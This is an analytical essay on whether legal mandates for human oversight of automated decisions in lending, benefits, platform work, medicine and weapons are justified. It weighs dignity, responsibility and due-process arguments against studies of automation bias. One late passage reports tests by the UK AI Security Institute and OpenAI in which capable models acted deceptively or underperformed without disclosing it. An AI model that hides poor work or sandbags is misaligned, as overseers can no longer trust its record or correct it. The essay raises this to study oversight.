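With the clerk deciding, the bank made 610 loans and 38 of the borrowers defaulted, a rate of 6.2%. The software alone would have made 600 loans, to the 560 applicants whom both approved and the 40 whom the clerk refused. Of the 560, 28 defaulted, so the software's default rate would have been between 4.7%, if none of the 40 had defaulted, and 11.3%, if all of them had. It would have been lower than the clerk's only if nine or fewer of the 40 had defaulted. The bank cannot know how many would have, because it never lent to them.

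Collecting the same kind of records for longer does not help. After 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the bank would have better estimates of the default rates it can observe, but the possible range for the software alone would still run from 4.7% to 11.3%. The records do contain one hint in the software's favour, since people the clerk approved against the software's advice defaulted four times as often as people both approved. But that is not evidence about the people whom only the clerk refused.

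A parallel trial avoids the problem. Clerks still decide most cases, but the bank follows the software's advice in a random sample of the cases where the two disagree. Among 100,000 applications, the software would approve 4,000 that the clerks would refuse. Suppose the bank lends to 400 of these applicants, chosen at random, and 60 default. Because the choice was random, the bank can estimate that about 15% of all 4,000, or 600 people, would have defaulted. The software alone would then have made 60,000 loans with about 3,400 defaults, a rate of 5.7%, compared with 6.2% with the clerks. Allowing for chance variation in a sample of 400, the software's rate would probably be between 5.4% and 5.9%, still below 6.2%.

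If a bank ran lending software in the background, with no power to decide, it could identify the cases where the software and its staff disagreed, but not which decisions were right. To find that out, it would have to make some of the disputed loans. A mandate with no exceptions would rule out such a trial, but Article 22 of the GDPR would let the bank ask applicants for explicit consent to an automated decision. Applicants who agree may differ from those who do not.

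This problem is less severe where someone can check the system's answer without acting on it. Two teachers can re-mark an exam that software has marked, and engineers can test face-matching software on volunteers whose identity they know. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of weapons before they are fielded, though a test range cannot fully reproduce a war. A real trial of a system that decides whether to launch nuclear weapons is unthinkable.

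Article 14 generally lets a system act by itself while a person watches, so companies can build a record of how it performs without help. But the record will lack the most informative cases, those in which the person intervened. If a recruiter stops a hiring tool because its rejections look odd, nobody finds out whether the tool was making a mistake.

The evidence is poorest where people take oversight most seriously. If a clerk always follows the software's decisions, the bank has a complete record of how the loans the software approved turned out. But the bank could hardly show that record to a legislature without admitting that the clerk wasn't really reviewing the decisions.

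Missing evidence can also protect lax rules. Where software has always decided alone, nobody knows how well people would have done, so legislators considering a new mandate have little evidence about whether human oversight would improve decisions. Even good evidence may fail to persuade. Pierson argues that politics is so complex that people tend to absorb information that fits their existing views and filter out the rest. Opponents of automated lending could accept the bank's figures on loan defaults and still object that it had measured the wrong thing, since the figures do not show how many creditworthy people the software would have turned away.

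### When delay is useful

According to *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, political scientists usually assume that governments with more veto players can commit to a policy more easily but have more trouble adapting it. For AI oversight, slow adaptation has some value because early evidence of reliability can mislead. A bank's lending model that did well in good years may fail in a recession, and a company may have tuned its system to the test. If repeal takes two years, some of these faults will be discovered while the bank still employs reviewers who can deal with them. This matters because a bank can dismiss reviewers much faster than it can recruit and train new ones.

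The same veto players would delay a stricter rule if the present one proved too weak. Waiting is costly if the evidence is right. In the example, for every 100,000 applications, the bank would make about 1,000 more loans with the clerks than with the software alone, and have about 400 more defaults. A legislature might reasonably accept that for a year or two while a trial continued, but it would have much less reason to if the mandate prohibited the trial, because the evidence would not improve in the meantime.

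## Who defends the mandates, and on what grounds

Defenders of human-oversight mandates include data protection authorities, rights groups, trade unions, doctors and humanitarian organisations. Some argue that people catch machines' mistakes, and others that a person should make certain decisions however accurate the machine is. Evidence that a machine performs well could defeat only the first argument, so how hard a mandate is to repeal depends partly on which argument its defenders rely on.

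### The dispute over Article 22

The Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would reword Article 22, which now grants a right against solely automated decisions and then lists three exceptions. The new text would instead permit such decisions only in those three situations. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

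The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors the EU's own institutions, responded in a joint opinion in February 2026. They want Article 22 to remain a prohibition, as the CJEU reads it, and fear that companies would interpret a list of permitted cases too broadly. But they agree with the Commission that a company may let software decide even where a person could in theory do so. They would move that point to a recital and add that an automated decision is necessary only if no equally effective and less intrusive method exists. The EDPB's press release *Digital Omnibus* lists Article 22 among the changes that need "fine-tuning". The regulators' strongest objections were to the new definition of personal data.

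The privacy group noyb, chaired by Max Schrems, was also fairly relaxed about this proposal. noyb's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) recommends rejecting seven of the proposals outright but only improving this one. The group thinks that a right and a list of permitted cases have the same legal effect, though it wants a recital to confirm this. It is more worried about what happens in practice. It says many companies try to avoid dealing with customers at all, so someone who asks for human intervention may get an automated email signed with a generic name. It wants the law to specify that only meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22.

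EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in March that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality (EDRi, 2026). By July it opposed reopening the GDPR's article on automated decisions at all, arguing that automated systems are often opaque and may reproduce or amplify bias (*Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article*, 2026). If legislators do reopen the article, EDRi wants stronger rights to human intervention and to contest decisions.

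### What business federations want

BusinessEurope, which represents national business federations, objects to how some regulators read the word "necessary". According to its paper *Making the General Data Protection Regulation More Effective* (2026), these regulators argue that an automated decision cannot be necessary if people have historically done the task, and that consent counts only if the customer could have chosen a human from the start. BusinessEurope says this reading often prevents online contracts and automated claims processing. It proposes letting a company with a legitimate interest satisfy Article 22 by carrying out the checks the AI Act requires.

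BusinessEurope's *Ensuring Effective Burden Reduction in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that automation is meant to handle routine cases while people oversee the critical ones, and that the AI Act would still cover high-risk uses. This division of labour is reasonable, but the AI Act is a poor substitute for Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and its Article 14 gives a rejected applicant no right to a human review.

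Most of the federations do not want to abolish that right. In June 2026, 11 national federations, including those of Germany, France and Italy, urged governments to reject the Council's draft of the GDPR changes. The *Joint Business Statement* (2026), published by the Czech signatory, SPCR, supports turning Article 22 into a list of permitted cases but would keep the safeguards in paragraph 3, including human intervention, unchanged. The dispute between these federations and the rights groups is therefore largely about whether a person must be involved before a refusal or only after it.

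The federations base their case on efficiency and legal certainty. None of these three documents includes figures on how accurate automated decisions are, so if the EU loosens Article 22 in response, it will be doing so without evidence from them that the software deserves more trust.

### The Platform Work Directive

While the EU debates loosening one mandate, it has adopted a stricter one for people who find work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that about 43 million people in the EU do such work, and that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign tasks, set pay and dismiss them. The Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) lists human oversight among its purposes.

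WageIndicator's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2024) explains that, under the directive, a person must make serious decisions such as dismissing a worker or suspending an account. Equinet (2024), a network of equality bodies, summarises the remaining duties. Qualified staff must monitor and regularly evaluate the automated systems, and the platform may not punish them for what they do in that role. Workers can demand an explanation and a review of a decision. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

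This rule goes further than Article 22, which lets a company automate a decision on the basis of a contract or consent. A delivery rider cannot waive the right to have a person decide on a dismissal, and the requirement applies even if the platform's software is right every time.

Most riders cannot use these rights yet, because member states must first write them into national law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only four countries met the deadline of 2 December 2026, apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had urged governments to act. Trade unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws as they implement the new rules, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement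 law protecting delivery*.

The directive has no sunset clause. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024) gives 2 December 2029 as the deadline for reviewing the directive and 31 December 9999, a placeholder, as the end of its validity.

In sectors such as transport, unions often defend oversight because their members do the overseeing. In platform work, software manages the members, and the person who must decide works for the platform. The rule therefore brings the unions few jobs, but it gives them someone to argue with when an app cuts off a member's income overnight.

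### Doctors and nurses

American doctors have defended human decisions mainly against insurers. The California Medical Association sponsored a state law, in force since January 2025, that forbids health insurers to let software alone deny, delay or reduce care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. In an American Medical Association survey published in February 2025, 61% of doctors feared that insurers' use of AI was increasing denials.

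The law restricts refusals but lets software approve treatment without a doctor. This is more consistent with a worry that patients will be wrongly denied care than with a belief that only doctors should make medical decisions.

Nursing bodies put more weight on responsibility. The American Nurses Association said in 2022 that AI may support a nurse's judgment but not replace it, and that nurses remain accountable for their practice even when technology fails. Both professions also have an interest in keeping work that software might take over, which is a reason to check their claims but does not make them false.

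### Humanitarian groups and a former platoon leader

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), written after the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms, makes three objections to autonomous weapons. The weapons would have trouble telling civilians from combatants, partly because they miss subtle signs of what people intend. Their opacity would make it hard to hold operators or developers accountable. Biases in their algorithms could disproportionately harm groups including people of colour, women and people with disabilities. The group wants governments to ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest by treaty. It also wrote that the Pentagon's January memo had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment, but that requirement is in Directive 3000.09, which was still in force when the president ordered an update to it in June.

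The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and for restrictions on all others. Its reasons include the risk to civilians and an ethical objection to replacing human decisions about life and death with machine processes.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues that AI should inform decisions to fire but never make them. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos holds his view even though he accepts that AI might have flagged contradictions in the reports and changed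 the outcome.

Ramos gives two separate reasons for human oversight. One is that machines cannot judge a chaotic street, where a crouching child might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. The story gives this claim little support, since the human judgment in it failed. The other is that a machine, however well it shot, could not have taken responsibility as Ramos did when he immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

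### Which grounds performance data can defeat

Most defenders value human involvement both for its results, such as fewer errors, and for its own sake or because someone is entitled to it. Philosophers call the first kind of ground instrumental and the second non-instrumental. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a defender would still want human involvement if the system never made a mistake.

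| Defender | Ground that performance data could defeat | Ground that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| EDRi | Software may be biased | People must be able to contest decisions |
| US medical and nursing bodies | Patients may wrongly lose care | A professional must answer for the decision |
| Human Rights Watch | Weapons may hit civilians or discriminate | Someone must be accountable |
| Ramos | Machines misread chaotic situations | A commander must take responsibility |

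The grounds in the right-hand column may still be unsound, even though accuracy figures cannot refute them. They depend on premises about what people owe each other, and critics dispute several of those premises.

### Dignity

Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns did much to shape the dignity argument about weapons. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, set it out in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012. Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, took it up in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council.

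1. Nobody may deliberately kill a human being unless a person has considered whether that human being should die.
2. A machine cannot consider this, because it only matches data to a description of a target.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no person considers it either.
4. So the weapon wrongs the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets and it never makes a mistake.

The first premise seems too broad, because it would also rule out shelling enemy positions without knowing who is in them. Artillery crews do this, and the law of war allows it. Defenders can answer that someone judged the attack as a whole. But that answer weakens the third premise, because a commander who considers who is likely to be in a small area before sending an autonomous weapon there for an hour has also judged an attack as a whole. The argument is therefore stronger against weapons that roam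 widely for days than against those with tight limits. The second premise is plausible for present systems, but it concerns what machines can understand, and a record of accurate shooting would not settle that question.

If an autonomous weapon killed fewer bystanders than soldiers do, banning it to protect the dignity of its targets would lead to more bystander deaths. Heyns addressed this objection and held that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide to kill, no level of technical competence can justify letting them do so. His position is consistent, but it would place a heavy burden on bystanders.

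The dignity argument also appears in data protection law. In *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones compares how Europe and the United States have treated automation. European law came to protect a person's dignity by requiring human involvement, whereas American law promoted full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. The European view assumes that a clerk treats people as individuals while software treats them as bundles of data, but a clerk who adds up points from a table may not treat them as individuals either. Jones's comparison also raises the possibility that the insult of being judged by software is partly a matter of convention, and so might fade as people get used to automated decisions. It would still be a real insult in the meantime, since most insults depend on convention.

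### Responsibility

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons leave a gap where a responsible person should be.

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Programmers cannot fairly answer for a weapon's choices if they could neither predict nor control them.
3. The commander who deployed it cannot either, for the same reason.
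4. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So it is not permissible to use such a weapon.

Critics mostly attack the premise about the commander. If tests show that a weapon mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle once in 1,000 encounters, a commander who sends it down a busy road knows the risk and can be held responsible for taking it. Performance data can therefore weaken Sparrow's argument, even though the argument is not about accuracy, by establishing how often and in what conditions the weapon fails. The gap would remain for a weapon that failed rarely but in ways nobody could foresee.

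Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), reject the first premise. They think the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for each death. A well-built bridge may collapse in a freak storm without anyone deserving blame, and few people think it was wrong to build it. Sparrow's defenders can reply that deliberate killing needs more justification than building a bridge. That seems right, but it makes Sparrow's argument much weaker when applied to loans or exam marks.

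Adding a person does not necessarily close the responsibility gap. An operator with three seconds to approve each target has little more control than Sparrow's commander. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The responsibility argument supports a mandate only if the overseer has enough time, information and authority to deserve the blame.

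### Reasons and a hearing

The third argument comes from the idea of fair procedure, and applies mainly to offices and employers.

1. An institution that seriously harms someone's interests owes that person its real reasons and a chance to answer them.
2. The chance is worthless unless whoever hears the answer can understand it and change the decision.
3. Only a person can do that.
4. So the institution must make a person available.

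Few people reject the first two premises for important decisions. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* mentions Uber and Ola drivers who lost their work through automated decisions and had to go to court to see their own work data. They won in 2023. Without that data, they could hardly have contested the decisions.

The third premise is less secure. The CJEU has suggested that a company might explain a credit score by stating how different data would have changed it, and software can calculate this. A language model can also read a letter of complaint and recommend a different result based on a new fact. Human officials do not always give their real reasons, and may not know them.

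Software lacks the authority to make an exception. If a claimant misses a deadline because of a house fire and the rules do not mention fires, somebody must decide whether to excuse the delay. A legislature could give software that power, but it might reasonably want to keep it with people whom voters can hold accountable, at least indirectly.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that a person must be available after the decision. It supports the safeguards in Article 22(3) and the review that platform workers can demand, but it does not show that a person must make every decision. It also does not apply on a battlefield, where soldiers do not give the enemy a hearing.

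### Huq's challenge

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the main justifications for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning about individuals, and harmful side effects on others. Huq found that none justifies a general right to a human decision, and instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A system is calibrated in the statistical sense if about 90% of the claimants it gives a 90% chance of being eligible are eligible. Huq's right would also have to deal with discrimination, privacy and due process.

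This is a strong reply to anyone who compares software with an ideal official, because real officials get tired, follow hunches and treat similar people differently. But Huq's alternative still involves people, because a judge eventually hears the complaint if claimants can enforce their right in court. The conclusion is also about a general right, so it does not rule out narrower rights where a decision is unusually grave or impossible to reverse.

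### A benefits system fairer than any official

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 disability benefit claims a year, and its officials get 8% of them wrong. Trials have proved that new software gets only 2% wrong and treats different groups more equally than any official does. In both cases, half the mistakes are refusals of people who qualify, so the officials wrongly refuse 4,000 people a year and the software would wrongly refuse 1,000.

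Anyone who wants officials to keep deciding every claim has to justify it to the other 3,000. An appeal to dignity will not persuade many of them, because they may well think the agency would show them more respect by paying them. The responsibility argument is also weak here, since the agency can answer for a system whose error rate it knows and can correct a mistake by paying arrears.

The argument that claimants are owed reasons and a hearing still holds, but the agency can provide both by letting refused claimants take their case to an official. Suppose the software refuses 30,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 3,000 ask for a review. The officials still get 8% of the cases they review wrong.

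| Wrongly refused people among the 3,000 | Wrong refusals corrected | Sound refusals overturned | Total mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 460 | 200 | 1,740 |
| 240 | about 221 | about 221 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 92 | 232 | 2,140 |

Without any review, the software would make 2,000 mistakes. Even fairly error-prone officials reduce that number if more than 8% of the people who ask for a review were wrongly refused, which is quite possible because people who know they qualify have more reason to ask. If people ask roughly at random, as in the last row, the reviews add 140 mistakes. But they still get money to 92 people who qualify, and the extra mistakes are payments to people who don't. A legislature could reasonably accept those payments in order to give people a hearing.

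The case for requiring a human decision before the machine acts is stronger for weapons, because a later review cannot undo a killing. Reversibility may therefore be a better guide than accuracy alone to where a mandate should require that decision.

### Which defenders should change their minds

The data protection authorities would have to change their position least if such evidence emerged. They accept an automated decision as necessary for a contract when no less intrusive method is equally effective, and a clerk would no longer be equally effective if software clearly did the job better. Article 22 contains no accuracy test, but on this reading accuracy could help justify an automated decision under the contract exception.

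EDRi should drop its objection to automated decisions as a default wherever a system has proved fairer than the people it replaced, though it could still insist on explanations and human review. Doctors who oppose automated refusals because patients wrongly go without care should also drop their objection wherever the software has proved to make fewer of these mistakes. Those who think a professional must answer for every refusal could keep that view, but they would have to defend it to patients whose care the software would have approved.

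Human Rights Watch should drop its objections about civilians and bias for any weapon that had proved better than soldiers on both counts in realistic conditions. Its concern about accountability would need a different answer, such as clear rules on liability and weapons that fail predictably. The ICRC's ethical objection would remain. Ramos already accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few civilians to confuse them. If they worked as well in a city, only his objection about responsibility would remain.

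Platform workers have little reason to drop their support for the mandates if the apps become more accurate. They mainly object that an app can end their income without anyone listening to them, and a more accurate app would do that too. They might accept automatic dismissal if a person reviewed it before it took effect, but the directive already requires something close to that.

The business federations should be open to evidence as well. If trials showed automated refusals were less accurate than a clerk's, the savings would be a weak reason to allow them without involving a person first.

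Few defenders on either side have said what results would change their minds. An organisation that defends a mandate on several grounds can also fall back on the others when one fails, so even excellent performance data may persuade fewer defenders than it should.

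## Does required human oversight work?

People who defend human oversight for its results assume that humans notice when a machine is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, with mostly discouraging findings. But their experiments measure everyday mistakes much better than rare disasters.

### What 41 policies took for granted

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The texts rarely cite evidence that oversight protects anyone. Those that mention research on how people use algorithms usually express doubts.

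Green concludes from the research that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police in London judged face matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges tend to make the opposite mistake, overriding a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green thinks the job itself is part of the problem. An agency adopts software because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than predicting.

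A judge who detains someone against a tool's advice isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the judge may be weighing a fact that the tool doesn't include. The racial gap between defendants with equal scores is harder to justify.

Green also claims that oversight rules legitimise flawed tools, because they reassure the public and give agencies someone else to blame. Detroit police once arrested a man based on a face match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detectives, and the three companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department had chosen to buy it.

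Courts can fall into the same habit. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so.

Officials in these cases used human reviewers as an excuse. The claim that agencies would have rejected bad tools if the law had not offered them that excuse is plausible but less well supported, because the cases do not show how many would have done so.

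### What a person adds to the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. If an exam has a standard deviation of 10 marks, a g of 0.5 is a gap of five marks.

On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone, which is equivalent to 2.3 marks in that exam. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

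Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to do the searching, reading and calculation. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

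The 0.53 figure supports giving people AI tools but not requiring human oversight, because the case for a mandate depends on how much the person adds to the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, and the experiments that measured it may differ from the rest. Results also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work.

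Both analyses nonetheless reach the same general conclusion, and the earlier one suggests that the drawbacks of requiring human oversight grow as software improves. In the experiments, people and AI performed a task together, so the findings apply more directly to a clerk who makes decisions with advice from software than to a supervisor who watches a system and can stop it.

### Recruiters and lenders who followed a biased system

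The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

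The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough and may even perpetuate discrimination.

This is the most relevant experiment for the EU's mandates, since it put people from the right professions in roughly the role that Article 14 of the AI Act describes. The result is unsurprising, because discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions, and a recruiter who looks at one candidate at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them. An auditor who can look at 10,000 decisions together has a better chance of noticing it. So the experiment is stronger evidence against relying on case-by-case review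 to prevent bias than against having people check a system's overall results. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring software, note that few experiments have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two combined.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias can cause people to fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or to follow wrong advice. Researchers find the second error easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes one method, counting how often a person who was right at first switches to the system's wrong answer.

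*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
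|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may not apply in a hospital. The researchers made up the suggestions, and users might soon stop trusting a product that was wrong 30% of the time. A tool that is wrong once in 100 scans gives radiologists less reason for suspicion, so they could be even less vigilant.

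Other settings produce far smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, then switched to a wrong AI answer at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Answering first may have protected them, and Green cites experiments in which it improved how people used algorithms. But the task and the people also differed from those in the mammogram study, so the smaller effect can't be attributed to answering first alone.

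The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI. An office that counts how many files each clerk closes per hour therefore discourages clerks from making the corrections they are employed to make.

The law can also discourage doctors from overriding AI. Doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). If so, doctors might seldom dare to override the software even if their hospital gave them full authority to do so.

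Reviewers' habits also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old practice. A trial that ended after a few months would have missed the drift. The Kentucky judges also illustrate why telling reviewers to disagree more often is a poor remedy. They may reject more bad advice, but they will probably reject more good advice too.

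### Doctors alone, AI alone and both together

Medicine offers the most direct comparisons between experts and AI. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system starts with little information about a patient and works step by step (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026), whereas many medical AI models receive all the details at once. It uses a simulated panel of experts to select questions, order tests and revise its diagnosis based on the results.

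The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Doctors found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

The size of the system's lead depends on which doctors it is compared with. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, described the system as four times as accurate as experienced doctors. It was 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up, as real doctors do. That is still a very large lead, and the result on ordinary emergencies shows that it extends beyond medical puzzles.

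Simulated cases cannot show whether patients would get better. EconoTimes notes that the study did not measure treatment or patients' health, and that it compared the system with individual doctors, not teams of specialists. Somebody had also already written down the facts of each case, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or refuse a test. Cases that a journal chose for their difficulty also reveal little about how often a system would find diseases in people who have nothing seriously wrong with them.

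Anyone deciding whether the law should require a doctor would also need to know how AI alone compares with doctors who supervise AI, but the published comparison covers only AI and doctors. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO while doctors assess them independently. This would avoid some of the problems of simulation, but the study as described would still not show what a supervising doctor adds.

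Other studies report smaller leads for AI or mixed results. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency room cases, compared with 55% for doctors. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that a Harvard-led study found language models accurate at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possible explanations beforehand. A doctor could help by thinking of a disease missing from the AI's list, provided that the doctor had not read the list first and stopped considering other diseases.

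Trials of doctors using AI have had less impressive results than tests of AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises two randomised trials of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. In one, access to the model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, even though the model did well by itself. In the other, access modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care. More recent work suggests that doctors improve more when they are trained in AI or have a structured way of working with it.

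These results weaken the case for requiring a doctor to decide. If a model alone outperforms a doctor with access to it, the doctor is either ignoring good advice or failing to find it. But the doctors in these trials were using an unfamiliar tool as a reference, and nobody had asked them to check its answers. A doctor who only had to approve or reject a finished diagnosis might do better, or might approve nearly everything.

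*AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026), an opinion piece in Reason, argues for fewer restrictions on medical AI. Even so, it says AI is unlikely to take over health care soon, and argues that AI could do more to assist doctors.

### Evidence in favour of oversight

People sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to estimate the risk to children when callers report neglect or abuse. Green, who is otherwise critical, cites an evaluation that found staff overrode many of the software's errors. Perhaps staff had information from the call that the software lacked. That would fit the 2024 meta-analysis, which found that people improve results where they are the better judges.

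Professionals do not always absorb what AI tells them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which some doctors received help from a chatbot. The researchers checked whether these doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of other doctors. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. These results are reassuring about copying, but they do not show that the doctors would have caught a dangerous error, and they may only mean that the chatbot had little influence.

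Another reason for caution is that a good record is weaker evidence of reliability if a system can hide poor work or behave differently once people rely on it. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable general-purpose models, and the developer OpenAI both reported tests in which such models acted deceptively or underperformed without disclosing it. This concern does not apply to a fixed formula that adds up credit points, so it does not justify keeping a clerk to check one.

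For systems that the oversight requirement does cover, the reports strengthen the case for people being able to intervene, but they also suggest that an ordinary reviewer is less likely to know when to do so. Someone who overlooks obvious mistakes will probably also overlook hidden ones. Effective oversight of these models may depend less on reading their answers than on independent tests, records of what they did and limits on what they can access.

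### Three conclusions from the same finding

People who agree that reviewers miss many errors can still disagree about what the law should do. Some might conclude that it should stop requiring reviewers, and others that it should require better ones. Green concludes that agencies should often not use the software at all. Each conclusion depends on a further assumption beyond the finding that reviewers miss errors.

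Anyone who wants to drop the human reviewer has to show that the software does at least as well alone. A reviewer who catches only one error in five still helps if they do no harm elsewhere, so the case for dropping the requirement depends on how often reviewers overturn correct decisions as well as how often they miss wrong ones. The meta-analyses give some support for dropping it where AI clearly performs better. Even then, the change is justified only if the reviewer serves no other purpose, such as hearing an applicant's objections.

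Those who want stronger oversight need to show that better review would catch substantially more errors at a reasonable cost. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing pathologists how confident the system is, requiring them to document their agreement before a result enters the medical record, and maintaining their ability to read slides unaided. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not damage anyone's career. These measures address known causes of the problem, but documentation can become a formality, and Green doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem.

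Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, proposed testing whether human oversight works. If tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse, the brief argues, nobody should rely on it. The proposal doesn't specify what an agency should do instead. The agency could trust the software, improve the review or return to having officials decide without the software.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. If an agency could not do this, officials would decide without the algorithm. This would improve decisions only if officials do better alone than with a flawed tool, and they may not. People with generative AI have on average done better than people alone, and Green accepts evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants. But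 Green's approach is clearly right for a face-matching system that is wrong 96% of the time.

### Ordinary mistakes and rare disasters

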